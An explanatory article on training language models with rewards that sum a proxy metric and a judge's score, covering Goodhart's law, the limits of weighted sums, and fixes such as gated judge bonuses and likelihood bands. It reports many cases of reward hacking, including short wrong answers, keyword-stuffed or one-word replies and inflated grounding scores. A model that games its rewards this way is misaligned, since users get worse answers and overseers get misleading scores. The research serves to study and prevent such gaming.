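# Rewards that combine a proxy metric with a judged quality score, and how they are gamed

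## What is a mixed reward, and why combine a metric with a judge?

A mixed reward is a single training score for an AI model, calculated as a weighted sum of a quantity that a program can measure and a quality score that another model gives. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use such rewards late in training, when the model already writes fluent text but still needs to be shifted towards the answers people want. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the well-graded ones more likely. A program can grade arithmetic by comparing the answer with a key, but there is no key for a patient leaflet or a covering letter, so developers combine measures that each capture some of what they want.

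Some of those parts are *proxy metrics*. A proxy metric is a quantity that a fixed procedure computes and that stands in for a piece of the goal: a readability formula, the share of stated constraints an answer satisfies, the number of clicks it draws. The rest are *judged scores*, which come from a *judge*, a model that reads an answer and rates its quality. Write x for the prompt and y for the answer. The simplest mixed reward is then

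R(x, y) = w·m(x, y) + (1 − w)·j(x, y)

where m is the proxy metric, j is the judged score and w, a number between 0 and 1, is the *stated weight*, the coefficient the designer writes down. Suppose m is a leaflet's readability and j a judge's rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With w = 0.3, a leaflet that scores 0.9 for readability and 0.6 with the judge earns 0.27 + 0.42 = 0.69. The weight also fixes an exchange rate. At w = 0.3, a gain of 0.07 in readability makes up exactly for a loss of 0.03 in judged quality.

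*OPERA* (2026) has this two-term shape for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, with weights α and 1 − α, and uses a plain right-or-wrong reward for mathematics. Many rewards have more terms. The general form is

R = w₁·m₁ + w₂·m₂ + … + wₖ·mₖ + w₀·j

and the weights need not add up to one, since only their ratios affect which of two answers scores higher. The emotion-recognition system in *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026) trains on six components, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Accuracy has a weight of 4, two checks on the use of evidence have 2 each, citation has 1, and format and reasoning structure have 0.5 each. Accuracy can therefore supply 40% of the largest possible reward.

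A fuller example, with both metrics and judges in it, comes from Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. Their reward is

R = (r + c + α·g) / (2 + α)

The term c is a proxy metric. It is the share of a prompt's hard constraints, such as length limits or forbidden words, that the answer satisfies according to small checking programs. The other two terms are judged scores. For r, a language model marks each criterion in a list written for that prompt as yes, part or no (1, 0.5 or 0), and r is the weighted average of those marks. For g, the same model scores the whole answer out of ten, and the designers divide that score by ten so that its larger scale does not dominate the other terms. At α = 1, each term has a third of the weight. If a prompt has no checkable constraints, c is dropped and the reward depends only on r and g.

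### How training uses the number

The model under training is called the *policy*, and it is best to think of it as a distribution over possible answers to each prompt. One round of training goes as follows. The policy samples several answers to a prompt, and the scoring procedure computes R for each. Training then subtracts a baseline b, often the average reward of the answers to that prompt, and adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction

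(R(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)

averaged over the samples, where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. Answers above the baseline become more probable and answers below it less so, in proportion to the gap. Nothing else about quality enters the update. If the designer cares about something that moves neither m nor j, training has no information about it.

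Most versions of the loop also include a *KL penalty* for moving away from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π₀ is the starting model. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence. The penalty is useful because a judge is most reliable on the kind of text its makers used to build it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty also slows learning, and that several recent teams have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They add that dropping it is riskier when the reward includes a judge.

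Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a widely used form of this loop. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for the reasoning model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 16 answers to each question and 32 questions per step. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from a recent version of itself but set no firm limit on its total change over training.

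### What each part contributes

A constraint checker takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same answer the same score, but it can check only a limited range of properties. Weng and colleagues use their checkers only for surface properties such as length, counts and formatting, and state that such programs cannot verify facts or the validity of an argument.

A narrow metric can beat a general judge in its own domain, but the case for using one has to be made task by task. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports that a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters picked the better of two English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time on a hard test set, compared with 80% for the far larger GPT-4o. For Chinese-to-English translations, the metric was right 59% of the time and GPT-4o 77%.

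Rewarding a metric also tends to improve what it measures while making something else worse. DeepSeek's model often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a trial on a smaller model, language mixing grew steadily worse without this reward and stayed under control with it. Mathematics scores held up, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable output.

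There are two main kinds of judge. A *reward model* learns from pairs of answers in which people (or another AI system) have marked the better one. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(R*(a) − R*(b)), where R* is the true reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training fits the reward model's scores to the recorded choices. A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model that receives the scoring criteria in its instructions and returns a score. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists both, along with rule-based functions, as the standard sources of reward. Either kind of judge can rate answers that nobody has a formula for scoring, such as a poem or a piece of advice.

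The price is bias, for instance towards long or confident answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as q + B + ε, where q is the true quality of the answer, B the joint effect of the judge's biases and ε random noise. Put that into the two-term formula and the reward becomes

R = w·m + (1 − w)·(q + B + ε)

Noise tends to average out over many samples, but the judge's bias B does not, and the policy can learn what raises it. A larger w shrinks B and q by the same factor, so adjusting the weight alone cannot remove the judge's bias while keeping its breadth.

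Designers hope that the two scores fail on different answers. The checker should penalize a charming reply that exceeds the word limit, and the judge should penalize an empty reply that meets every constraint. Weng and colleagues have some direct evidence for this from training the same 7-billion-parameter model several times, changing only the reward. An off-the-shelf reward model alone raised the score on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, by 8.3 points but lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, by 1.0. Their two judged scores together raised WritingBench by 8.0 and IFEval by 8.6. With the checkers added, the gains were 8.9 and 12.1.

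That is encouraging, but the larger improvement is on a benchmark made up of checkable constraints, which are what the added term measures. On writing, the checkers added less than a point. The runs were also fairly short, at about 800 steps, and a policy may need longer to find a reward's weaknesses.

### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and Goodhart's law

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. DeepSeek encountered it in the final stage of training its reasoning model. For general prompts, the reward in that stage was an unweighted sum of a reward model's score, a format check and the language share described above. When DeepSeek trained for longer against its reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, fell. DeepSeek attributed this to biases in the reward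 model, and it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

The same run shows *over-optimisation*, the stage of training at which the reward still rises while true quality falls. Over-optimisation overlaps with reward hacking, but reward hacking describes how the policy earns its reward and can begin earlier. For example, the policy may start padding answers to raise the judge's score while the answers are still improving overall. Nobody can compute true quality directly, so detecting over-optimisation requires a *held-out evaluation*, a measurement that estimates true quality and is not part of the reward.

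In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the reward on both old and new prompts, but the reward does not quite measure what was intended. Testing on new prompts with the same reward will not reveal this problem.

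The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to target the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures that the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon ...". The paper is easiest to find in its reprint, Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Goodhart meant the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, according to a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

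The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities, and credited a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. Her version is catchier, but it leaves out that Goodhart's sentence is about a *relationship* between two quantities, which held until people put pressure on it. A proxy metric may still measure readability well after training starts, while the link between readability and a good leaflet breaks down.

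Goodhart later helped to put the idea into algebra in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper considers a statistician who fits a scoring formula on honest data, then applies it to people who know the formula and can inflate their own figures at a cost. If a feature has weight β and inflating it by an amount a costs (c/2)·a², the person gains β·a in score, so the best choice is a = β/c. This raises the score by β²/c without changing the outcome it is supposed to predict, so doubling the weight quadruples the false gain. The exact formula does not carry over to a language model in training, which does not weigh costs like a loan applicant, but the components most at risk are plausibly still those with large weights that the policy can inflate easily.

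### Three questions about a mixture

A developer who reports that a mixed reward works may mean that it is an accurate predictor, that it is a good training target, or that its weights are well chosen, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

One can test whether the mixture *predicts quality* by scoring a fixed set of answers and checking the ranking against human preferences or known correct choices. On RewardBench v2, a benchmark of this kind, the full reward of Weng and colleagues scored 85.1, while the overall mark g alone scored 80.0.

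Whether a reward is a *good training target* depends on the answers the policy will produce after training on it, so one has to train the policy and then test it on a held-out evaluation. The result can disagree with the reward's own benchmark score, as it does in the same study. The off-the-shelf reward model scored 84.1 on RewardBench v2, compared with 77.0 for the criteria list r alone. But training on the reward model raised the policy's average over three benchmarks from 40.3 to 44.2, while training on the criteria list raised it to 47.2. This is a single case, and perhaps one that favours the criteria list, because two of the three benchmarks test instruction-following, which suits a list of explicit requirements. But Gehrmann also describes a poor correlation between reward models' benchmark scores and the performance of the models that train on them.

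To judge whether the weights were well chosen, we have to compare them with other weights for the same use. Weng and colleagues set α = 1 for ranking fixed answers but let it shrink steadily during training, on the intuition that an overall impression helps most early on. They did not compare that schedule with a constant weight or any other schedule. Their experiments show that the mixture ranks answers well and that a policy can improve by training on it, but not whether a different α would have worked better.

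## How can one weighted sum prefer a worse answer?

For some sets of answers no good weight exists, so even a careful comparison of weights may not find one. This can happen even when both scorers work as intended. Adding two scores lets a high one make up for a low one, and the weight determines how much of one score is needed to offset a shortfall in the other.

### A weight is a price

Take the two-term reward R = w·m + (1 − w)·j and edit an answer so that its metric changes by Δm and its judged score by Δj. The reward stays the same when

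w·Δm + (1 − w)·Δj = 0, which means Δj = −(w / (1 − w))·Δm

So a gain in the metric offsets a loss in judged score w/(1 − w) times as large. This ratio is 1 at w = 0.5 and 4 at w = 0.8, and it is the same at every level. Raising a leaflet's readability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.9 to 1.0, although the first change might make the leaflet usable and readers might not notice the second.

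People who set weights often have importance in mind rather than prices. Statisticians who build indexes of national performance have the same habit, and Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, show why it is a mistake. They lower one variable by a unit and ask how much another must rise to keep the index constant. In a weighted sum the answer is the ratio of the two weights, whatever the starting values. That ratio depends on the units. In their example, a sustainability index trades one percentage point of protected species for 100 million euros of GDP. If the designers switch to GDP per head, the same trade becomes roughly 100 euros a head, and the weight on GDP has to change even though nobody has changed their mind about its importance. Rescaling the variables first does not remove the problem. For a mixed reward, then, w = 0.5 does not mean that the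 metric and the judge matter equally. (The spread of the scores during training alters their influence again, which is a separate matter.)

Munda and Nardo call the underlying property compensability, meaning that enough of one thing makes up for a lack of another. In a summed index, enough economic growth can always offset environmental destruction. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) advises against a linear sum where analysts would not accept such a trade. A patient leaflet is one such case, because short sentences do not make up for a wrong dose.

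### An example in which the good weights disappear

The following numbers are illustrative. A policy can write three answers to a prompt. The honest answer is the one the designer wants. The stuffed answer fully satisfies the metric but reads badly, and the flattering answer gets a high score from the judge but neglects the constraints. The last row shows an improved version of the stuffed answer, which is discussed later.

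| Answer | Metric | Judge | R at w = 0.30 | R at w = 0.43 | R at w = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.740 | 0.714 | 0.680 |
| Stuffed | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.615 | 0.687 | 0.780 |
| Flattering | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.790 | 0.699 | 0.580 |
| Stuffed, improved | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.685 | 0.744 | 0.820 |

If we leave out the last row for now, the honest answer comes first only when w is between 0.40 and about 0.467. It scores 0.3 higher than the flattering answer on the metric and 0.2 lower on judged quality, so it wins if a metric point is worth more than 0.2/0.3 = 0.667 judged points, which requires w above 0.40. It scores 0.4 lower than the stuffed answer on the metric and 0.35 higher on judged quality, so it wins if a metric point is worth less than 0.35/0.4 = 0.875 judged points, which requires w below about 0.467. A designer who tries several weights could find this range and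 reasonably settle on 0.43.

Suppose the policy learns to stuff more smoothly, and the judge's score for the stuffed answer rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The honest answer is as good as before, but its lead in judged score shrinks to 0.25, so it now beats the stuffed answer only if w is below about 0.385. It still needs w above 0.40 to beat the flattering answer, so no weight makes the honest answer win. The flattering answer wins when w is below about 0.391, and the stuffed one wins when w is above that. If a designer notices the stuffing and lowers w enough to stop it, the policy will produce flattery instead.

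### Only the outer edge is within reach

On a plot of the answers with the metric on the horizontal axis and the judged score on the vertical, all points with the same reward lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w). The answer that maximises R is the last attainable point this line touches as it moves up and to the right. Changing w changes the slope, but no value of w selects a point in a dent between two others, below the straight line joining them.

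The improved stuffed answer puts the honest one in such a dent, so one of the two gamed answers beats it at every w. A blend of four parts flattering answer to three parts stuffed has an average metric of 0.6, the same as the honest answer, and an average judged score of about 0.807, slightly above the honest answer's 0.8. The blend therefore earns a higher reward than the honest answer at every w below 1. Its reward is an average of the two gamed rewards, so at least one gamed answer earns as much as the blend does. At w = 1, the stuffed answer wins.

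The same argument works for any set of points, and *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026) gives a short general proof. The weighted sum, which researchers in multi-objective optimisation call *linear scalarisation*, can select only points on the outer convex edge of the attainable set, roughly where a rubber band stretched around the points would touch them. An option is *Pareto optimal* if no other option improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. The honest answer is Pareto optimal among the individual answers, but no weight selects it.

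*A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* (2023) credits this limit to Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, among others. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), a standard source for reinforcement learning, gives the example of a mining company with three possible sites. Two sites each yield plenty of one mineral, and the third yields some of both. The owner may prefer the third because it serves clients with different interests, but if its total yield is too low, no pair of mineral prices will make it the best choice. When the whole frontier bows inwards, a weighted sum can reach only its two ends, according to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024). Adjusting w would then make the policy jump from one end to the other. In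 an experiment in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a learner using a linear sum found only extreme solutions. A rule based on the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point did substantially better, though it also missed some solutions.

Language models choose their answers at random, which raises a good objection to applying this to them. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that linear weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise. That is correct, because blending fills in the dents in the Pareto front, but the result is about a policy's average scores. In the example, a policy that flatters four times out of seven and stuffs the other three has better averages than a policy that is always honest. The honest policy is therefore no longer Pareto optimal on averages, although the mixed policy still gives every reader either a stuffed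 answer or a flattering one.

With the KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x)·exp(R/β), so honest answers keep some probability, and a lot of it if the starting model strongly favoured them. The penalty doesn't change the ranking by R, and the weaker it is, the more that ranking determines which answers the policy gives.

A single reward generally cannot express a goal such as "meet at least 90% of constraints on average and, subject to that, maximise the average judged score". *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single reward can reproduce a goal's ranking of all policies only if the goal amounts to a linear weighting of the average scores. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out thresholds on averages, strict priorities and "maximise the worst score". A designer can still apply a threshold to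 each answer separately, as a gate does.

### Three routes to gaming

A policy can raise a mixed reward without giving better answers by inflating the metric or the judged score, or by trading one for the other even when both are accurate.

Inflating the metric means raising m without increasing the property it stands for. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, describes a search agent that probably did this. Its reward added the correctness of the answer to its "grounding", the overlap between the answer's words and the passages the agent had retrieved, and subtracted penalties for excessive tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8% at step 500. By step 1,000 it had fallen to about 19.9%, while the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was 88%. The agent had learned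 to produce answers that looked well supported. Verma blames the sum itself, because every part adds to the total whether or not the answer is right, and argues that new weights would only replace this hack with another. The three-answer example shows how that can happen. Verma's own evidence for this claim is weaker, because the follow-up run changed the maximum length and kept the same reward. That run also collapsed, so the length limit is an unlikely cause, but the run did not test other weights.

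A policy can inflate the judged score by exploiting the judge's bias, the term B in the previous section's formula. At w = 0.3, the exchange rate is such that an unearned 0.1 from the judge offsets a loss of 0.23 in the metric, so a policy that exploits this bias can ignore many constraints without lowering its total reward.

The trading route is easier to miss because each scorer works as intended when checked separately. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and a controlled length. All three measured what they were meant to. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The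 model had settled on short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earn two points out of three.

A correct, tidy, short answer would have earned all three points, so the weighted sum did give the best answer the top score, but the model could not produce that answer reliably. Yuan and colleagues note that hard problems need long reasoning, which may hit the length limit before the model closes its answer properly and so lose the format and length points as well. As a simplification, suppose a long attempt earns 3 points if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while giving up with a short, tidy answer always earns 2. The long attempt then earns more on average only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. On harder problems, where the model succeeds less often than that, giving up earns more.

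Doubling the weight on accuracy relative to each of the other parts lowers that threshold to one in two, which should help without curing the problem. The results fit:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before training | Equal weights | Accuracy weighted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.4% | 72.0% | 80.2% |
| AMC | 55.3% | 33.8% | 45.4% |
| AIME (hardest) | 26.0% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Average | 55.9% | 37.5% | 45.9% |

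Even with the double weight, the model was worse at mathematics after training than before it.

Changing the weights can also fail to have the intended effect. In principle, raising the weight on one component can never lower that component in the answer that maximises the sum, but training may not find that answer. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models to produce models of business processes, with rewards that emphasised different aspects of quality. Giving an aspect extra weight often failed to improve it. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, every weighted reward raised pragmatic quality (roughly, how easy the result is to understand) at the expense of correct syntax, whichever aspect the reward emphasised. Similarly, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that when one objective is much easier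 than the others, the model often maximises that one regardless of the weights.

### When is a sum harmless?

A weighted sum is safe to optimize if true quality is linear in the two scores, in the ratio the designer chose, and if the policy cannot easily inflate either score. The second condition corresponds to a high cost of faking a feature in Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

A weighted sum can prefer a worse answer if its weights are in the wrong ratio, even when true quality is also a weighted sum of the same two scores. Suppose true quality is (m + 2j)/3, where m is the metric and j is the judged score, so a point of metric is worth half a point of judged score. The designer sets w = 0.5, which weights them equally. If the policy gains 0.10 in the metric and loses 0.08 in the judged score, the reward rises by 0.01 and true quality falls by 0.02. The same happens whenever the policy loses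 more than 0.5 but less than 1 point of judged score for each point of metric it gains.

How much that matters depends on which trade-offs the policy can make. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward hackable if changing the policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding each room equally is unhackable, because no combination gets a higher reward while being worth less. If the third room is worth 3, equal rewards are hackable, because cleaning the first two rooms gets a higher reward than cleaning the third alone but is worth only 2.5. So rough weights can be good enough when there are few options. When the options include every randomised policy, the only unhackable rewards are constant ones and those that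 rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

By that standard, practically every mixed reward for a language model is hackable. This makes the standard less useful than it sounds, because a reward counts as hackable if a harmful change exists, even if training is unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

A weighted sum seems to do least harm when its parts rise together. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work, with two objectives. On one coding benchmark, a single harness scored best on both objectives by the final generation, so any positive weights would have picked it. Yuan and colleagues also trained on scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were highly correlated. Equal weights raised the average from 57.9 to 78.9 out of 100,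 and their own method, which adjusts the weights during training, reached only 79.5. The result suggests that the policy was not sacrificing one score for another. However, the same reward model supplied the scores for training and for the final test, so a bias that inflated all three scores would also have raised the average.

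## What happens when a model games the measurable part, and does a judge help?

Constraint checkers are useful for studying how metrics are gamed because they rarely make mistakes about what they check. If a prompt requires a keyword five times, for example, a short program can count the occurrences. A policy that games such a checker satisfies the constraint but neglects the rest of the prompt.

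### Training on the checkers alone

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, added one or more checkable constraints to each of a set of ordinary instructions and trained models with GRPO on a reward based only on meeting those constraints. To test whether the models could also follow new constraints, they built IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts with 58 kinds of constraint absent from the training data.

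After training, an 8-billion-parameter model from the open Tülu 3 family did much better on the tests graded by checkers, rising from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench and from 81.1 to 92.2 on the older IFEval. But it fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general requests. Its scores on math and general knowledge tests dropped by only one to two points, so the model had mostly kept its abilities and changed how it answered.

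In one of the printed examples, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also requires at least 972 words, four given keywords, six highlighted passages and the word "interview" at least five times. The model's output is a long string of the required words, repeated in bold, with no price in it.

Some loss of quality is expected when a model follows an unusual constraint, even if it isn't gaming the metric. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write the best one-sentence summary of a text if each word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet. A lower judged score on constrained prompts is therefore weak evidence of gaming. The drop on AlpacaEval 2 is stronger evidence, because its prompts mostly lack such constraints and the model still answered them worse.

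*Tulu 3* (2024) had already described the same problem, over-optimisation on constraint prompts. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) also ran into it, in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, while building a Russian-language model for applications inside one company. When checkers were the only reward, the model quickly learned to write minimal, meaningless answers that passed the checks.

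*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measures gaming directly with trap instructions that invite a known shortcut. One trap asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and gives `<<title>>` as the pattern. A model takes the shortcut if it returns `<<title>>` instead of writing a real title. When only scripts checked the answers in training, the share of traps the model fell for peaked at about 66%. The traps did not affect the reward, so the model had no incentive to learn to avoid them.

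### What a judge's bonus wins back

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to repair the damage with a judge, a reward model trained on general preferences. Write V for the reward from the checkers and S for the judged score. The combined reward F is

- F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- F = V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score over a large set of answers. Suppose satisfying a prompt's constraint gives V = 1. A good answer that satisfies it gets a reward of 2, a keyword-stuffed answer gets 0.5, and an answer that misses the constraint gets 0, however good it is. Stuffing still gets a higher reward than ignoring the constraint, but a policy that can satisfy the constraint and answer the request well now gets four times as much reward for doing both as for stuffing.

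This is not quite the weighted sum from the earlier sections, because the judge only passes or fails each answer. The policy gains nothing by raising S from 7.5 to 9, so it has less to gain from exploiting the judge's quirks, but also no incentive to improve an answer that already passes. Using a single threshold for all prompts is another weakness, because if every constraint-satisfying answer to a prompt scores on the same side of 7, they all get the same bonus or penalty and the judge doesn't help separate the good ones from the bad.

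| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and judge | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Adding the judge recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval 2, but it also erased 6.1 of the 11.1 points gained on IFEval and 14.6 of the 19.1 gained on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the model's instruction-following scores as slightly lower, which is fair for IFEval. But on IFBench, which they built to test unfamiliar constraints, the model lost about three-quarters of its gain.

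The reward may not explain all of the recovery. The run with the judge sampled 8 answers per prompt, compared with 16 in the general set-up, and its scores are from step 1,100. AlpacaEval 2 also relies on a judge, so part of the recovery could reflect preferences that its judge shares with the reward model. Still, the scores moved in the direction one would expect if the policy had been sacrificing quality to score higher on the constraints and the judge had made doing so less rewarding.

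Tsymboi and colleagues used a similar correction but set the threshold separately for each prompt. They had a stronger model write several answers, averaged the reward model's scores for them, and penalised any training answer that passed the checkers but scored below that average. The resulting model's score rose from 0.787 to 0.827 on a Russian version of IFEval and from 92.5 to 94.9 on a public set of hard Russian prompts, but fell from 66.0 to 64.3 on a benchmark drawn from the company's own traffic. The correction therefore seems to have prevented the collapse, with a small drop on the requests the company cares about most. They published no scores for the checker-only run, so it is hard to judge how much the correction helped.

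The same team had less success training all the skills at once. In a single run on an 8-billion-parameter model, rewards for following constraints and for calling software tools raised the instruction-following score from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered the tool-calling score from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding the general reward model fixed the drop in tool-calling but lowered instruction-following to 0.687, below its starting score. Tsymboi and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each skill and merged their parameters.

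For tool-calling, extra training examples fixed a gamed metric without a judge. The model was rewarded only for an exact match with the expected output, and it could easily exploit this by calling a tool whenever in doubt. In the added examples, no available tool was relevant, so a needless call lost the reward. This works when the designer can write down the cases in which the shortcut fails, which is harder for a task like "write something worth reading".

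Adding a judge can also make results worse when the metric already measures the goal well. *Tulu 3* reports an experiment in which verifiable rewards alone did better than verifiable rewards combined with a reward model's scores, which seemed to add noise. Much of that work concerned mathematics, where the checker tests the answer itself and a general judge can add little.

The judge's criteria also matter. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) object in *LIFT* that the reward model in Pyatkin and colleagues' bonus rates overall quality and cannot tell whether an answer has done the requested task. In *LIFT*'s training tasks, the model must write a document with a given outline, and each section has its own requirements. A section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships might have to be in German, use the word "tournament" three times and trace the event back to its first official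 edition. Programs check the countable requirements, and a judge checks each content requirement separately. The reward is a weighted sum of these results, with 10% for following the outline and 90% for everything else, so an empty but well-formatted document earns almost nothing.

Goldstein and colleagues found much less gaming with this reward than with the checker-only training data from Pyatkin's group. Training with this reward also did not lower the score on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with criteria written by experts, whereas the checker-only training did. However, the tasks changed along with the reward, and an empty answer may be less likely to score well when the prompt asks for a whole document. Even on these narrow questions, the judge's agreement with human annotators was only 0.73, measured as an F1 score where 1 is perfect.

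### Quality falls even when the constraint is easy

The trade-off between satisfying constraints and answering well also shows up in the strongest models. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had three language models rate how well frontier models answered the requests in IFBench. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower ratings. All of them answered well without the constraints, and the models that satisfied the most constraints lost the most quality when the constraints were put back. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 on one request without its constraint. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.

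Comparing finished models cannot show that the training reward caused this, since the models differ in many other ways. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained their own models in five settings: two small Qwen3 models, each with and without a written reasoning stage, and the Tülu model from Pyatkin's experiments. On average, training on checkers alone raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98% to 44.93% and lowered judged quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

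They then separated the answers by whether the model had satisfied the constraints before training. Quality fell by 2.05 points on average where the model went from failing to passing, and some of that drop could be due to the difficulty of meeting a hard constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points where the model had passed both before and after training. The constraint can't explain this second drop, because the old model had met it with a better answer.

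One prompt asks the model to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, the model wrote a sound explanation that met the constraint and scored 7. After training, its whole answer was the word "config". This is probably because a real explanation will sometimes repeat a word too often, while a one-word answer never can, so the one-word answer earns more reward on average. Yuan and colleagues' mathematics model had come to give short wrong answers for a similar reason.

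Constraints on individual words, which were hardest for the original models, brought the largest gains in constraint satisfaction, the largest losses in quality and markedly shorter answers.

### Using likelihood in place of a judge

Yoon and colleagues propose a repair that needs no judge. Let x be the request without its constraints, c the constraints and y the answer. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

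The denominator does not depend on the answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The checkers stand in for the first term, which is high when the answer satisfies the constraints. The checker-only reward omits the second term, which is high when the answer is a plausible reply to the request. "config" is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, but the checker-only reward doesn't penalize it for that.

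An obvious fix is to reward the missing term. The starting model π₀ can score any answer by its average log-probability per token,

ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) · Σₜ log π₀(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎)

where |y| is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the sum runs over them. But ℓ is itself a proxy metric, and a policy can game it like any other. When Yoon and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen3 model a bonus of 0.1·exp(ℓ) for answers that satisfied at least one constraint, the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Average answer length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Likelihood went up as intended, from −1.50 to −0.68. Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, which is lower than the 2.16 that training on the checkers alone had produced.

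Their actual method, CALIF, pays for likelihood only within a band. Before training, the starting model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The likelihoods of these two answers, both scored against the request alone, become the lower bound ℓ₀ and the upper bound ℓ₁. If v is the share of constraints satisfied, the reward is

- v if ℓ(y) < ℓ₀
- v + 0.1 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ(y) ≤ ℓ₁ and v > 0
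- 0 if v = 0 or ℓ(y) > ℓ₁

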